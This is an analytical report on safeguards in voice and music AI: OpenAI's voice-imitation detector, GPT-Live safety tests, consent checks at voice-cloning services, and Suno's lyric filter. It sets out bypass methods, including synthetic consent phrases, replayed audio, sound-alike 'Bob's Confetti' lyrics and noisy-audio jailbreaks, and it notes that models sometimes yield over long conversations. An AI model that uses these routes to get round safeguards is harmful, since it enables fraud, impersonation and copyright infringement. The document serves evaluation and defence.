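OpenAI published these results for the detector. The last column is calculated from the precision.

| Language of the conversation | Precision | Recall | False alarms per 100 correct ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 | about 4 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 | about 5 |

The test covered roughly the 20 most widely spoken languages, and OpenAI warned that results would not be the same for all of them. One language could have many more false alarms than the others even with a combined figure of 0.95. OpenAI had already found differences between languages when it reused recordings from its human testers, and it said its moderation was cutting off more non-English conversations than necessary.

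The detector caught every deviation in the test set, which included speech in other approved voices, clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and various human recordings. The copied voices are the most relevant because the detector was built to catch them. A switch from one approved voice to another may be easier to detect, since a company can choose voices that sound distinct.

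OpenAI did not give the number of samples, so readers cannot tell from a perfect score how low the detector's true miss rate is. If a detector catches all of *n* independent samples, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level, which is 3% for 100 samples and 0.3% for 1,000. The estimate also assumes that real deviations resemble the ones tested, and the model's imitation of a user who already sounds much like the approved voice would be harder to catch.

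The 100% claim also applies only to "meaningful deviations" from the approved voice, so someone has to decide how far a voice can drift before the change is meaningful. If the model gradually picked up a user's accent or rhythm, the detector might be correct to ignore it under OpenAI's definition, even if the user found it disturbing.

The precision is even harder to apply to ordinary use. Suppose half the test samples were deviations. A precision of 0.96 would then mean that the detector wrongly flagged about 4% of normal samples. At that rate, in 100,000 real conversations of which 100 contained a deviation, it would raise 100 correct alarms and about 4,200 false ones. If the test set were mostly normal speech, the false alarm rate would be much lower. Without knowing what share of the test samples were deviations, one can't calculate how often the detector ended conversations by mistake.

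### Singing, music and naming the speaker

Limiting a model to approved voices does not stop it from singing a copyrighted song. Besides the trained refusals, music filter and early singing ban mentioned above, OpenAI adapted some of its text filters to spoken conversations in Advanced Voice Mode, the ChatGPT feature that used GPT-4o.

The bans on music and singing are broad, which makes them easier to enforce. A filter that detects music doesn't need a library of songs, and it should catch a tune whose lyrics have been changed. But it also blocks a nursery rhyme or a melody the user wrote. The instruction not to sing is weaker because it depends on the model following it. OpenAI said it would track how well these measures worked, but gave no figures on this in the system card.

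A voice restriction with exceptions can lead a model to refuse permitted requests. OpenAI also trained GPT-4o not to identify people by the sound of their voices, but allowed it to name the source of a famous quotation. If a stranger recites "four score and seven years ago", the model may answer Abraham Lincoln. In OpenAI's tests, training raised the share of correct refusals from 83% to 98% and the share of permitted questions answered from 70% to 83%. The model still refused about one in six permitted questions.

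### Why live speech is harder to check than a picture

An output filter can take an extra second to check a picture before the user sees it, but in live speech that second may be long enough for the user to hear what the filter was supposed to stop.

Suppose a model speaks at 150 words a minute, or one word every 400 milliseconds, and slips into the wrong voice partway through a reply. Its detector needs half a second of speech to recognise a voice, 200 milliseconds to reach a decision and another 100 to stop the sound. These times are invented, but they show the sequence:

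| Time since the voice changed | Event | Words heard in the wrong voice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The wrong voice begins | 0 |
| 500 ms | The detector has enough speech to judge | just over 1 |
| 700 ms | It decides that the voice doesn't match | nearly 2 |
| 800 ms | The sound stops | 2 |

The system could keep the user from hearing any of the wrong voice by playing everything 800 milliseconds late, but every reply would also start later. OpenAI measured an average response time of 320 milliseconds for GPT-4o, close to that of a person in conversation. The delay would raise it to 1,120 milliseconds and bring back some of the long pauses that the single network was meant to remove.

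Another option, if the model generates speech faster than it plays, is to check the speech before the user hears it. If the model works at twice playback speed and the voice changes 1.1 seconds into the reply, the half-second of speech that the detector needs will be ready after 0.8 seconds. The detector can then stop the sound at 1.1 seconds, just before the user hears the change. Earlier changes would still be partly audible.

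Checking the meaning of speech usually takes longer than checking the voice. A sentence may become objectionable only in its last few words, and by then the user has heard the rest. At the speed above, a ten-word sentence lasts four seconds. If a transcript filter runs only after the sentence ends and takes another 300 milliseconds, the user hears the whole sentence before the filter finishes.

The harm done before the output is stopped depends on the content. Two words in a user's own voice are unsettling but of little use to a fraudster. Stopping after one sentence prevents most of the harm from instructions for a crime, which may take several minutes to read out, but not the harm from a slur, which takes only one word.

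A detector that decides sooner has less evidence, because it works from a shorter sample. Frequent checks also create more chances for a false alarm. A detector that runs twice a second makes 1,200 decisions in ten minutes of speech. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, and the errors were independent, about 11% of those ten-minute stretches would contain at least one. Successive checks analyze similar sounds, so real errors would tend to cluster and the share would be somewhat lower. Even so, a detector that ends the conversation at the first alarm needs a very low false-alarm rate.

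### GPT-Live and speech in both directions

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-Live replaced a voice mode that still ran on a model of the GPT-4o era, as the software developer Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing GPT‑Live*. The new models are full-duplex, meaning they listen and speak at the same time. The older model waited for the user to fall silent and could mistake a pause for the end of a turn. GPT-Live decides many times a second whether to talk, keep listening or interrupt. *One model talks another one thinks* names earlier full-duplex systems, including Moshi, from the French laboratory Kyutai.

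Full-duplex speech probably makes the timing problem harder. The model's next words can depend on what the user does while it is talking, so if it prepares much speech in advance, some of it will go out of date. A fixed delay would also be more disruptive, because a "mhmm" that arrives a second late sounds like an interruption.

GPT-Live also passes difficult questions to a more capable text model, initially GPT-5.5, and keeps the conversation going until the answer is ready. This may help because a filter could check the answer before GPT-Live speaks it, which is impossible for the improvised parts of the conversation.

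OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks on both the user's speech and the model's during a conversation. If the checks detect a possible problem, the system can steer the reply in a safer direction, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or show sources of help on the screen. It ends the conversation only in higher-risk cases. A user may barely notice a change of direction, so false alarms are less disruptive than they would be if the system always cut the user off. The system can therefore act on weaker evidence.

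ChatGPT users choose from nine preset voices, and OpenAI says safeguards prevent GPT-Live from imitating a real person. Since 31 July, OpenAI has also watermarked supported GPT-Live audio, which can help identify a recording afterwards.

OpenAI reported precision and recall for GPT-4o's voice detector, but the GPT-Live card gives no such figures. It reports that human testers, using the model without the surrounding filters, found that it complied with policy on voice cloning and impersonation by default. This is encouraging because it suggests that the model depends less on a detector than GPT-4o did. But the 2024 imitations were rare accidents, and testers who ask a model to copy a voice may never trigger one.

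### Spoken jailbreaks

Someone can attack a voice model with the same words they would type, or they can exploit the sound itself. Attacks that rely on words should be no harder to stop in speech than in text if the model's training carries over. OpenAI tested this on GPT-4o by converting its written safety tests into synthetic speech. The PDF edition of the system card reports safe replies to 95% of the written prompts and 93% of the spoken ones, while the web edition reports 99% and 100%. The exact rates are therefore doubtful, but speech did about as well as text in both editions. OpenAI also tested 27 English-speaking voices from many countries and found no difference in safety between speakers.

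The second kind of attack worried OpenAI more. It had anecdotal evidence that GPT-4o became less safe when the incoming audio was poor, noisy or echoing, and when someone interrupted the model while it was talking. OpenAI had not measured the effect, and its tests were badly suited to finding it because they used clean synthetic speech. The company acknowledged that these tests might miss the effects of background noise, tone of voice and several people talking at once. An attacker can add noise on purpose, and other users may add it by accident, for example by talking to the model in a car.

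OpenAI built two new tests for GPT-Live. One used recordings from users who had agreed to share them, chosen because the older Advanced Voice Mode had handled similar cases badly. The other used synthetic speech, with prompts written to probe the limits of the safety policies. The table shows the percentage of safe responses from the full-sized models.

| Category | Older model, user recordings | GPT-Live-1, user recordings | Older model, synthetic | GPT-Live-1, synthetic |
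|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 96 | 97 | 76 | 97 |
| Help with wrongdoing | 74 | 97 | 63 | 97 |
| Mental health | 90 | 90 | 57 | 84 |
| Personal data | 96 | 96 | 90 | 97 |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 88 | 82 | 72 | 91 |
| Self-harm | 89 | 96 | 72 | 98 |
| Hate | not tested | not tested | 87 | 100 |
| Gore | not tested | not tested | 61 | 97 |

On wrongdoing, unsafe responses to the user recordings fell from 26% to 3%, and from 40% to 6% for the smaller model offered to free users. Part of this improvement may come from how OpenAI chose the cases. If prompts are picked because an old model did badly on them, almost any different model will do better on some of them, even if it is no safer overall. The synthetic test has a similar bias because it concentrated on the areas where OpenAI expected its existing models to be weakest.

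On emotional reliance, GPT-Live-1 did much better than its predecessor on synthetic prompts and slightly worse on user recordings, though the decline was not statistically significant. OpenAI points out that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and that some users persist. A model that has learned to reject a clearly worded request can still give in gradually over a long conversation.

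These results are weak evidence about attacks through sound. OpenAI transcribed the user recordings before generating the responses, so much of the original noise may not have been tested, and the synthetic prompts were again converted from text. Human testers tried distorted audio. After two further rounds of testing, OpenAI concluded that its measures against the problems they had found were robust, but it published no attack success rate. An automated search for distortions that get past the restrictions, like the one TYPO made for text in pictures, would be a much harder test.

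### What changed for developers

On 10 September 2026, OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to developers. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) describes a wider choice of voices, with more accents, dialects and languages. Developers can set the tone, pace and style of the speech and connect the model to telephone lines. They can also choose which model handles reasoning in the background, including one from another company.

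GPT-Live's safety depends partly on the background model that handles the work it delegates. OpenAI tested GPT-Live with OpenAI's own models, whose safety training helps protect the delegated work. If a developer substitutes a model with weaker safeguards, the published results may not apply to that model's answers. GPT-Live-1 also gives developers a transcript of the conversation and the text of its replies, which they can run through their own filters. This can't replace a voice detector, because a transcript doesn't record whose voice the model used.

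Limiting the model to approved voices also does nothing to stop fraud that involves no imitation. A caller who claims to be from the bank can use any pleasant, unfamiliar voice. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1*, developers in the highest usage tier can run 500 conversations at once, at five cents a minute each plus the cost of the background model. To stop a scam on that scale, OpenAI has to recognise what the calls are for. Its human testers examined scams and manipulation, among other risks.

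A newer version, GPT-Live-1.1, has powered voice conversations for ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers since 15 October, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (2026). Developers got access on 19 November, 自由時報's *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026) reports. The new version recognises letters and numbers more reliably and follows instructions better. OpenAI has issued a separate system card for it, and the test results above are for GPT-Live-1.

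Developers can now apply for a custom voice, which is the larger departure from the 2024 approach. The approved voices are then no longer limited to recordings that OpenAI arranged with actors. A detector can still check that the model keeps to the voice a customer has registered, but not whether the person who owns that voice agreed to its use.

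## Voice-cloning services and proof of consent

A voice-cloning service lets a customer upload a recording of someone and type what that voice should say. It can't limit customers to a few preset voices, as a voice assistant can, because copying new voices is the product. It therefore needs a way to confirm that the person on the recording agreed to have their voice copied.

In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received a robocall in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the coming primary. A political consultant and a magician had made the clone with ElevenLabs, a leading voice-cloning service, according to *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Brookman, 2025), testimony to the US Senate for the product-testing organisation Consumer Reports. Days after the call, the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls (Tuquero,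 2024, *‘Not the AI election’*). The commission also fined the consultant $6 million. In June 2025, a jury acquitted the consultant of criminal charges.

### How a service copies a voice

In a common design, one model converts the voice sample into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes how the person sounds, including pitch, timbre and accent, but not what they said. A speech generator then combines the embedding with the typed text to produce new speech. Other systems treat the sample as the start of a recording and continue it, as GPT-4o did when it accidentally imitated its users.

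The generator has already learned from many speakers how human voices vary, so it needs only a short sample to identify what distinguishes a new voice. Speechify's voice-cloning service accepts clips of 5 to 60 seconds.

A voice sample doesn't show whether the speaker agreed to be cloned, or who uploaded the sample. It also can't serve as proof of identity the way a password can, because anyone who has posted a video of themselves talking has made their voice public and can't change it. To learn anything about consent, the service has to ask for something besides the sample.

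### A ticked box

Most voice-cloning services have asked users only to promise that they have consent. In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* assessed six products. Testers tried to clone an employee's voice with each one, using publicly available audio. The table combines Brookman's account with the prices that NBC Miami reported.

| Service | Evidence of consent | Account needed only a name or email address | Price of a clone |
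|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Ticked box or similar promise | No | $5 |
| Speechify | Ticked box or similar promise | Yes | Free |
| PlayHT | Ticked box or similar promise | Yes | Free |
| Lovo | Ticked box or similar promise | Yes | Free |
| Descript | Recorded consent statement | Yes | Free |
| Resemble AI | Live recording | No | $1 |

The testers easily cloned a voice with the first four products. They used only one voice per product, so the test could show which safeguards existed but not how often they failed.

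A ticked box proves only that someone clicked it, though it can help the company argue later that the customer broke the terms. Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent*, a 2024 survey of eight tools, reported that Lovo also offered an optional form for the voice owner's contact details. The form could have served as a check on consent if Lovo had required it and written to the owner before making the clone, provided the details were genuine.

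### A spoken consent phrase

A stronger check asks the owner of the voice to say something new. The service displays a sentence, the user records it, and transcription software confirms that the words are right. The service then compares the recording with the sample, or simply builds the clone from the consent recording. If *e* is the model that turns a recording into a voice embedding, the check with two recordings accepts the request when:

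words match, and similarity(*e*(consent recording), *e*(sample)) ≥ threshold

Requiring a recording of a specific sentence stops someone who has only found an old interview, since the interview is unlikely to contain that sentence. But the check fails if any step can be bypassed. Resemble AI required users to record in real time, and Consumer Reports got around this by playing existing audio from a computer. For that reason, NBC counted five of the six products as easy to get around, while Consumer Reports counted only the four that relied on users' promises.

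Speechify has since added a script for users to read. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), prepared by UCLA law students, reported that the service accepted a recording that didn't match the script and let users upload a file instead of reading it. The complaint argues only one side and doesn't say how many attempts were made, but the flaw it describes is basic. If nobody compares the recording with the script, the script proves no more than the ticked box, and customers may reasonably mistake it for a real check.

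A synthetic consent recording can pass a phrase check even when the check works as designed. The check compares the voice embedding of the recording with that of the sample, and a successful cloning tool produces speech with nearly the same embedding. The tool can generate any sentence, so the words will match too. As clones improve, they pass the check more reliably.

Proof News got past the script checks at Descript and Veed in this way. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024) did the same on a larger scale. In May 2024, the center's researchers ran 240 tests, trying to make each of six tools produce five false statements in each of eight politicians' voices. A test counted as a safeguard failure if at least two researchers agreed that the clip could mislead people. The table separates the ElevenLabs results by whether the tool recognised the politician.

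| Service | Consent phrase | Convincing fakes | Blocked | Unconvincing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speechify | No | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| PlayHT | No | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Invideo AI | Yes | 38 | 0 | 2 |
| Descript | Yes | 34 | 0 | 6 |
| Veed | Yes | 27 | 0 | 13 |
| ElevenLabs, five US and UK politicians | No | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| ElevenLabs, three EU politicians | No | 14 | 0 | 1 |

Overall, 193 tests (80%) produced a convincing fake. The three tools with a consent phrase did so in 99 of 120 tests and blocked none. Their other 21 clips were unconvincing, perhaps because copying a copy loses some quality. The researchers knew that every clip was fake, so their judgement of what would mislead a voter is only a rough guide.

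A written ban made no visible difference to the results. Speechify's terms prohibited deceptive clones made without explicit consent, while the Center found no explicit ban in PlayHT's terms, yet both services failed every test.

Veed's co-founder, Sabba Keynejad, told Proof News that the attack was "an unrealistic use case", because anyone who can fake the phrase has already cloned the voice elsewhere. A scammer who is satisfied with the first clone has no reason to make another. But the second service may offer better speech, more languages or matching video, and it will now have a false record of the owner's consent.

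A service could try to reject synthetic consent recordings. It has a good chance of recognising speech from its own generator, particularly if it watermarks the output. When Proof News uploaded a single clip made with ElevenLabs to the company's own detector, the result was 98% certainty that ElevenLabs had generated it. Speech from other companies' tools is harder to recognise, and NBC notes that detection software often has trouble telling real voices from synthetic ones. Keynejad called for the industry to cooperate. If companies shared their detectors, each could check consent recordings for speech generated by the others' tools.

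### Lists of protected voices

ElevenLabs did best in the 2024 test, with an overall failure rate of 35%, because it compared samples with a list of "no-go voices". It blocked all 25 attempts to clone the American and British politicians. But 14 of the 15 attempts on Emmanuel Macron, Ursula von der Leyen and Thierry Breton produced convincing fakes, because the list then covered only candidates in American and British elections.

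Voice-cloning services can fairly easily block more public figures. By 2025 ElevenLabs said it blocked hundreds of them, according to Biometric Update, and Veed had told Proof News that it now blocked well-known politicians and celebrities too. Speechify still accepted Biden's voice in 2026. The Consumer Federation of America cloned it from a speech and used the clone to repeat the message from the New Hampshire robocall. Speechify had also marketed a "Barack Obama voice simulator", which appeared in the product as "Mr. President", although users of its cloning page had to promise not to submit politicians' voices. According to the complaint, there was no sign that Obama had licensed the voice.

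A longer list produces more false matches, as with the lists of faces discussed earlier, and some people naturally sound like somebody famous. It is also unclear how well the lists stop people who try to get past them. In April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs to ask what percentage of attempts its real-time checks stop, and how many forbidden clones it had found only after they were made (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). Without such figures, the best public evidence is still the 25 blocked attempts from 2024, which used ordinary recordings of only five people.

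A list does not help private individuals. Consumer Reports collected accounts from people who had received calls in what sounded like a relative's voice, usually asking for money after an accident. One recipient had spent more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence and still fell for it. Such accounts can't establish that the caller used a clone, and this kind of scam is older than the technology. The FBI put losses to AI-related scams at $893 million in 2025, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026), but that figure isn't limited to voice scams. NBC found little research on how often audio scams involve AI.

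Children are easier to protect than other private people. ElevenLabs forbids cloning a child's voice, and a classifier can estimate a speaker's age without identifying them, though it will misjudge some people.

### Payment and identity checks

A credit card shows that someone could pay, and it gives investigators a lead if a fraudulent recording is discovered. Consumer Reports recommended collecting card details for this reason. A $5 fee is a weak deterrent when a scam can bring in thousands. Hassan's letter describes a man who went to prison for taking about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families, some of whom said they had heard a relative's cloned voice.

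Paywalls also have gaps. In *I cloned my voice in seconds using a free AI app*, a TechRadar reporter cloned a voice in a PlayHT app without starting the paid trial. Speechify sold cloning only to subscribers of its Studio product, but the Consumer Federation of America found that the resulting voice also worked in the company's free reading app. Grok had a similar problem on a larger scale, when a restriction in one product didn't apply in another. A company that relies on payment for traceability has to require it wherever people can use the cloned voice.

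Checking an identity document would link the customer more firmly to a real person, but it wouldn't show whose voice is on the recording. In the Consumer Reports test, Descript had the best evidence about the voice but almost none about the customer. ElevenLabs charged the customer and relied on the customer's own statement about the voice.

A service can combine the two kinds of evidence. The Consumer Federation of America suggests having the owner of the voice confirm the request from their own account. A customer who wants to clone a colleague's voice would name the colleague, who would receive a message and could refuse. A perfect imitation of the voice would no longer be enough, but the service would still have to verify who holds the second account, because a fraudster could invent a colleague and open one.

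### Screening the words

A text filter can check for speech that would be harmful in anyone's voice, whether or not the voice's owner consented to cloning. It is also the main check on fraud with ready-made voices, which need no cloning. ElevenLabs offers thousands of these, and Hassan's letter cites a collection of "flirty" ones that could suit a romance scammer.

The Consumer Federation of America gave Speechify texts modelled on known scams, including a fake delivery charge, a boss asking for gift cards, a tax demand and a grandchild in jail. Speechify read them all without a warning, in both stock and cloned voices. A simple classifier should recognise most of these texts, because they combine urgency, secrecy and a request for payment. But it would also flag crime dramas and banks' recorded scam warnings to customers.

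Such a filter has to be consistent. In the 2024 test, Invideo AI refused to produce a false bomb threat at polling stations, but only for two of the eight politicians, and it complied when the researchers repeated the request. Its language model could also make the content worse by itself. Given one or two sentences, it wrote a minute-long speech in which Biden's clone urged people to stay away from the polls. The service therefore has to check the finished script as well as the request, as with text in images.

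Text filters have less evidence to detect when the fraud depends on the voice. "Hi, it's me, can you ring me on this number?" is harmless unless the speaker is pretending to be someone's daughter. Some tools also convert a caller's speech into another voice as they talk, so there is no script to check in advance. The service would have to transcribe the call live, with the delays that affect every check on live speech.

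### Protective noise

People who publish recordings can also try to make them useless for cloning. The idea is to add a faint noise, δ, to a recording *x*. Software chooses the noise so that it changes the voice embedding as much as possible while staying below a loudness limit ε:

maximise distance(*e*(*x* + δ), *e*(*x*)), with the size of δ at most ε

A recording altered to prevent cloning sounds almost the same to a listener, but a cloning tool that extracts its embedding gets the wrong voice. The method appeals to actors and podcasters because it needs no cooperation from the service.

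Protective noise is a fragile defence. The software can only calculate the noise using encoders it has access to, so a cloning tool with a different encoder may be less affected. Compression, filtering and noise removal can weaken the protection, sometimes unintentionally, as when a website re-encodes an upload. Louder noise survives better but spoils the recording. The speaker also has to protect every recording, because a few unprotected seconds from an old video or a phone call are enough for a clone. Once a protected file is public, its owner can't update it when somebody finds a way to remove the noise. The noise may put off a casual copier, but a service shouldn't treat its absence as permission to clone the voice.

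### Lost voices, dubbing and parody

Stricter checks would also block people with good reasons to clone a voice. Those who have lost the ability to speak would benefit most, but they can't read out a consent phrase and may have only old recordings. People who know they are losing their speech can record the phrase in advance. For the rest, staff could check identity documents and a letter from a clinic. This would be slow, but few people would need it.

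In dubbing, the actor can usually consent, but someone else operates the software. Respeecher, which sells to film and game studios, requires a signed agreement and asks what the clone is for before making it. It was the only one of the eight companies Proof News examined that seemed to verify permission. The process takes time and money that a hobbyist, unlike a studio, probably doesn't have. A service could get similar evidence more cheaply by having the actor confirm from their own account.

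Consent requirements are hard to apply to parody, because its targets will seldom agree to have their voices cloned. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that a Texas campaign advertisement from that year used cloned voices to mock a candidate's voting record and stated only at the very end that it was an AI parody. ElevenLabs' rules in 2024 prohibited impersonating candidates "for non-satirical purposes", which left room for satire, but the list that helped enforce this rule blocked the voices on it even for satire.

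Blocking realistic clones of politicians still seems the better choice for a service that can't tell how customers will use a recording. As with ChatGPT's cartoons of election fraud, satire can work without realism, for example by using an impressionist or an obviously exaggerated voice. The case for exceptions is much stronger for people recovering their own voices, because they have no substitute.

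### What downloadable models change

Anyone with a suitable computer can also run a freely available cloning model at home. There is no account to suspend, and the user can delete any filter that comes with the software. Hassan's letter quotes research by the security company NCC Group, which found that people "with even limited technical and financial means" could clone voices, even in real time.

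This limits what commercial checks can achieve, but they still have some value. Brookman told the Senate that in the vast majority of the cases he described, the perpetrators had used commercial products, many of them free or very cheap, rather than building their own tools. They did so partly because the checks were so weak, and some would switch to running their own models if the checks improved. Others would give up, since installing a model takes more effort than ticking a box. The makers of the Biden robocall used a commercial service even though they had a political operation behind them.

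Downloadable models weaken the consent phrase more. Companies could agree to recognise one another's synthetic speech, as Veed's co-founder hoped, but someone running a model on their own computer need not watermark its output or follow any such agreement. They can generate the required sentence in the victim's voice, and a commercial service may accept it as proof of consent. Checks that depend on a voice sounding genuine will therefore keep getting less reliable as these models improve. Confirmation through the voice owner's verified account should remain useful for longer, because copying the voice doesn't give anyone access to the account.

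## Music: lyric filters and checks on uploaded recordings

Music services have an advantage over voice-cloning services because record companies have already published most of the songs that need protection, and a service can compare what users submit with a database. Suno does this with the lyrics users type and the recordings they upload. Its chief executive, Shulman (2026), explains in *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly* that Audible Magic, Musixmatch and other outside companies help. *Suno's product chief details its AI safeguards* (Wieduwilt, 2026) names a third provider, ACRCloud.

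Both checks are input filters that screen for copies, but a new performance can sound very much like an old song without using its exact words or any part of the recording.

### Lyrics that look different and sound the same

A lyric filter compares the submitted words with a library of protected lyrics. Suno doesn't publish how its filter does this. When the filter finds a match, Suno refuses the request and asks the user to change the words.

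Roh, Novack and colleagues (2025), in *Bob's Confetti*, got past the filter with nonsense lyrics that sounded like the original. They changed "mom's spaghetti", from Eminem's "Lose Yourself", to "Bob's confetti". The two phrases share no words, so a text comparison finds no match, but they have the same number of syllables, the same stress and nearly the same vowels.

A model that turns lyrics into songs learns from recordings paired with their words. It learns to convert spelling into singing, so phrases that sound alike should produce similar audio. The researchers argue that if the model has memorised a song, the right sequence of rhythms and phonemes (the sounds that make up words) can bring back the melody and arrangement that went with them in training. They call this phonetic memorisation. As with the image prompts discussed earlier, the filter and the generator treat the same text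 differently, because the filter compares words and the generator turns them into sounds.

Roh and colleagues had a language model write the replacement lyrics, then scored how closely each one followed the sound of the original:

Φ = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₇) / 7

The seven parts each range from 0 to 1 and compare the order of the phonemes, the rhymes, the number of syllables, the stresses, the set of phonemes used, the pattern of consonants and vowels, and the stressed vowels. For Korean, the researchers split each written syllable into its letters and gave each letter an approximate sound.

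### How closely Suno copied the songs

The researchers used Suno to make three versions of each of 11 rap, English-language pop and K-pop songs. AudioJudge, a grader built on an OpenAI audio model, compared each version with the original and gave it scores from 0 to 1. For comparison, the researchers tried random words and paraphrases that kept the meaning but not the sound. The last row of the table is calculated from the results for individual songs.

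| Lyrics given to Suno | Melody | Rhythm | Harmony | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Paraphrase | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Sound-alike, headline result | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Sound-alike, average of the 11 songs | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The study's headline figure of 91% similarity is therefore too high for the full set of songs, because the weakness ranges from slight to serious depending on the song. Seven songs averaged between 0.84 and 0.95, including Kendrick Lamar's "HUMBLE" and all four K-pop songs. The other four, including "Lose Yourself", averaged between 0.45 and 0.63. The lowest, the Beatles' "Let It Be", scored barely higher than the average paraphrase.

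Some of the similarity in rhythm would probably occur without memorisation, because lyrics with the same syllables and stresses as the original push any songwriter towards a similar rhythm. The paraphrases had different numbers of syllables, which helps explain their score of 0.13. Similarity in melody and harmony is better evidence of memorisation, because the words don't determine either. However, the comparison groups were small, with six songs generated from random words and eight from paraphrases.

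AudioJudge distinguished related songs from unrelated ones. On a scale of 0 to 100, it gave 65 to 92 to sound-alike versions paired with their originals and 12 to 30 to mismatched pairs. Its scores were less consistent with those from a second measure, CoverID. In the study's results table, a lower CoverID score means a closer match. "GENTLEMAN" by PSY had the best AudioJudge scores but ranked ninth of 11 on CoverID. Sabrina Carpenter's "Espresso" ranked second from bottom on AudioJudge but tied for first on CoverID.

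In a listening test, fifteen people also compared original songs with versions that YuE, a freely available song generator, had made from exact or paraphrased lyrics. On a five-point similarity scale, the median rating for exact lyrics ranged from about 2.9 in English to 3.7 in Mandarin, while paraphrases got 1.6 to 1.8. This supports the idea that lyrics can make a generator reproduce a tune it has memorised. The test didn't include sound-alike lyrics, so the evidence for those comes from automated scores and the published examples.

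The scores also measure how close the copies were, not how often altered lyrics got past Suno's filter. The researchers chose replacements that sounded especially close to the originals. Commercial services also change their filters over time.

### Exact lyrics and the model's idea of similarity

Suno's filter blocked exact English lyrics but accepted exact Chinese ones. Given Chinese lyrics, Suno produced a version of "光辉岁月", by the Hong Kong band Beyond, that scored 0.99 for melody, and one of Eason Chan's "单车" that scored 0.90. The existing comparison would catch these lyrics if the library included those songs, whereas the sound-alike attack calls for a new kind of filter.

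With YuE, the researchers could examine the model as well as its output. The average similarity between the original and altered lyrics of 13 songs was 0.90 in YuE's own embeddings, but only 0.71 when measured by a standard program for comparing meanings. For "Let It Be", the figures were 0.81 and 0.36.

This fits the idea that the generator relies more on sound than on meaning, but it doesn't prove it. Each embedding is an average over all the words in a lyric, and such averages can be similar even when the texts have little in common. "APT", by Rosé and Bruno Mars, is also an exception to the pattern. Its altered lyrics had a similarity of only 0.51 in YuE's embeddings, yet Suno's version scored 0.89 for melody. Suno may also represent lyrics quite differently from YuE.

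### A music video from nonsense lyrics

Roh and colleagues gave altered lyrics from "Lose Yourself" to Veo 3, Google's video generator, without describing a scene. Veo produced a video of a male rapper in a hooded top in a dimly lit city, much like the original music video. The exact lyrics produced a closer match, and the voice and rhythm were similar too. The researchers conclude that the sound of a lyric can cause a model to reproduce memorised images as well as music.

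The researchers give examples but no success rate. A hooded rapper on a dark street is also a common image, and Veo might have produced one for any text with the rhythm of rap. If the effect is real, it would be hard to block by filtering prompts, because the prompt doesn't mention anything in the video. The researchers suggest checking whether the finished video fits the prompt. This check would flag a rapper in a video about confetti, but it would also flag many harmless creative choices.

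### Could a filter compare sounds instead?

A provider could convert submitted lyrics into phonemes and look for protected songs that sound similar. Roh and colleagues expected an attack to stand out because it would match a song's sound but not its meaning. They tried this on three examples of each of three kinds of lyric:

| Lyrics compared with a protected song | Similarity of sound (Φ) | Shared words | Similarity of meaning |
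|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Paraphrase, commentary or similar theme | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Sound-alike attack | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

The test for different meanings failed because the attacks kept the sentence structure and many small words, so the software rated them closer in meaning to the originals than the harmless paraphrases were. But the sound score alone clearly separated the three groups. Nine examples are too few to set a threshold, and a filter based on sound would also catch parodies, which often follow the original's syllables and rhymes.

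The column for shared words shows that 60% of the distinct words in the two texts combined appeared in both, although the study describes its attack as removing all overlap in wording. A filter that flagged partial matches could have caught these examples without analyzing sound.

Suno's filter apparently needed a closer match than that. In the test for The Verge described earlier, Terrence O'Brien found that Suno flagged lyrics copied from a website and sang gibberish instead. Respelling a few words in Beyoncé's "Freedom" got the lyrics past the filter, and after the first verse and chorus no respelling was needed. Suno could make the filter react to shorter matches, but songs share many phrases about love, rain and the night, so it would then block original lyrics too.

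### When the provider's own tool writes the lyrics

Suno can also write lyrics, using a model called ReMi that it released in late 2024. ReMi produced the copies of well-known lyrics mentioned at the outset. Chris Novembrino, a music teacher in New Mexico, and one of his students found the problem. Neither had programming expertise. Their examples included the Eagles' "Take It Easy" and Don McLean's "American Pie". Sometimes ReMi stopped partway, which left one copied verse followed by a long instrumental.

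Complete Music Update repeated one example and got the complete lyrics of Midnight Oil's "Beds Are Burning", including Australian place names and other unusual words. The request named the band and the song, so the result was not accidental. Suno said at the time that it didn't allow descriptions based on artists in requests for music, but that restriction evidently didn't cover requests for lyrics. The researchers saw the problem with ReMi but not with Suno's other lyric setting.

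Exact copies are the easiest kind for a text filter to catch, so Suno probably checked lyrics from users but not those from its own model, ReMi. Running both through the same filter would fix this. Suno's *Safety Center* still describes the similarity checks as covering content that users submit, so it is unclear whether they now cover ReMi's lyrics as well.

An audio check would have found little, because ReMi copied only the words. Copying lyrics alone can still infringe copyright. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, points out that even displaying lyrics on a screen uses a protected right.

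### How an audio fingerprint identifies a recording

Suno announced in *Ensuring Content Integrity* that it uses technology from Audible Magic to check uploaded recordings. The matching method is not public. The explanation here describes a well-known kind of audio fingerprint, associated with the song-recognition app Shazam. Its similarity to Suno's detector is an inference.

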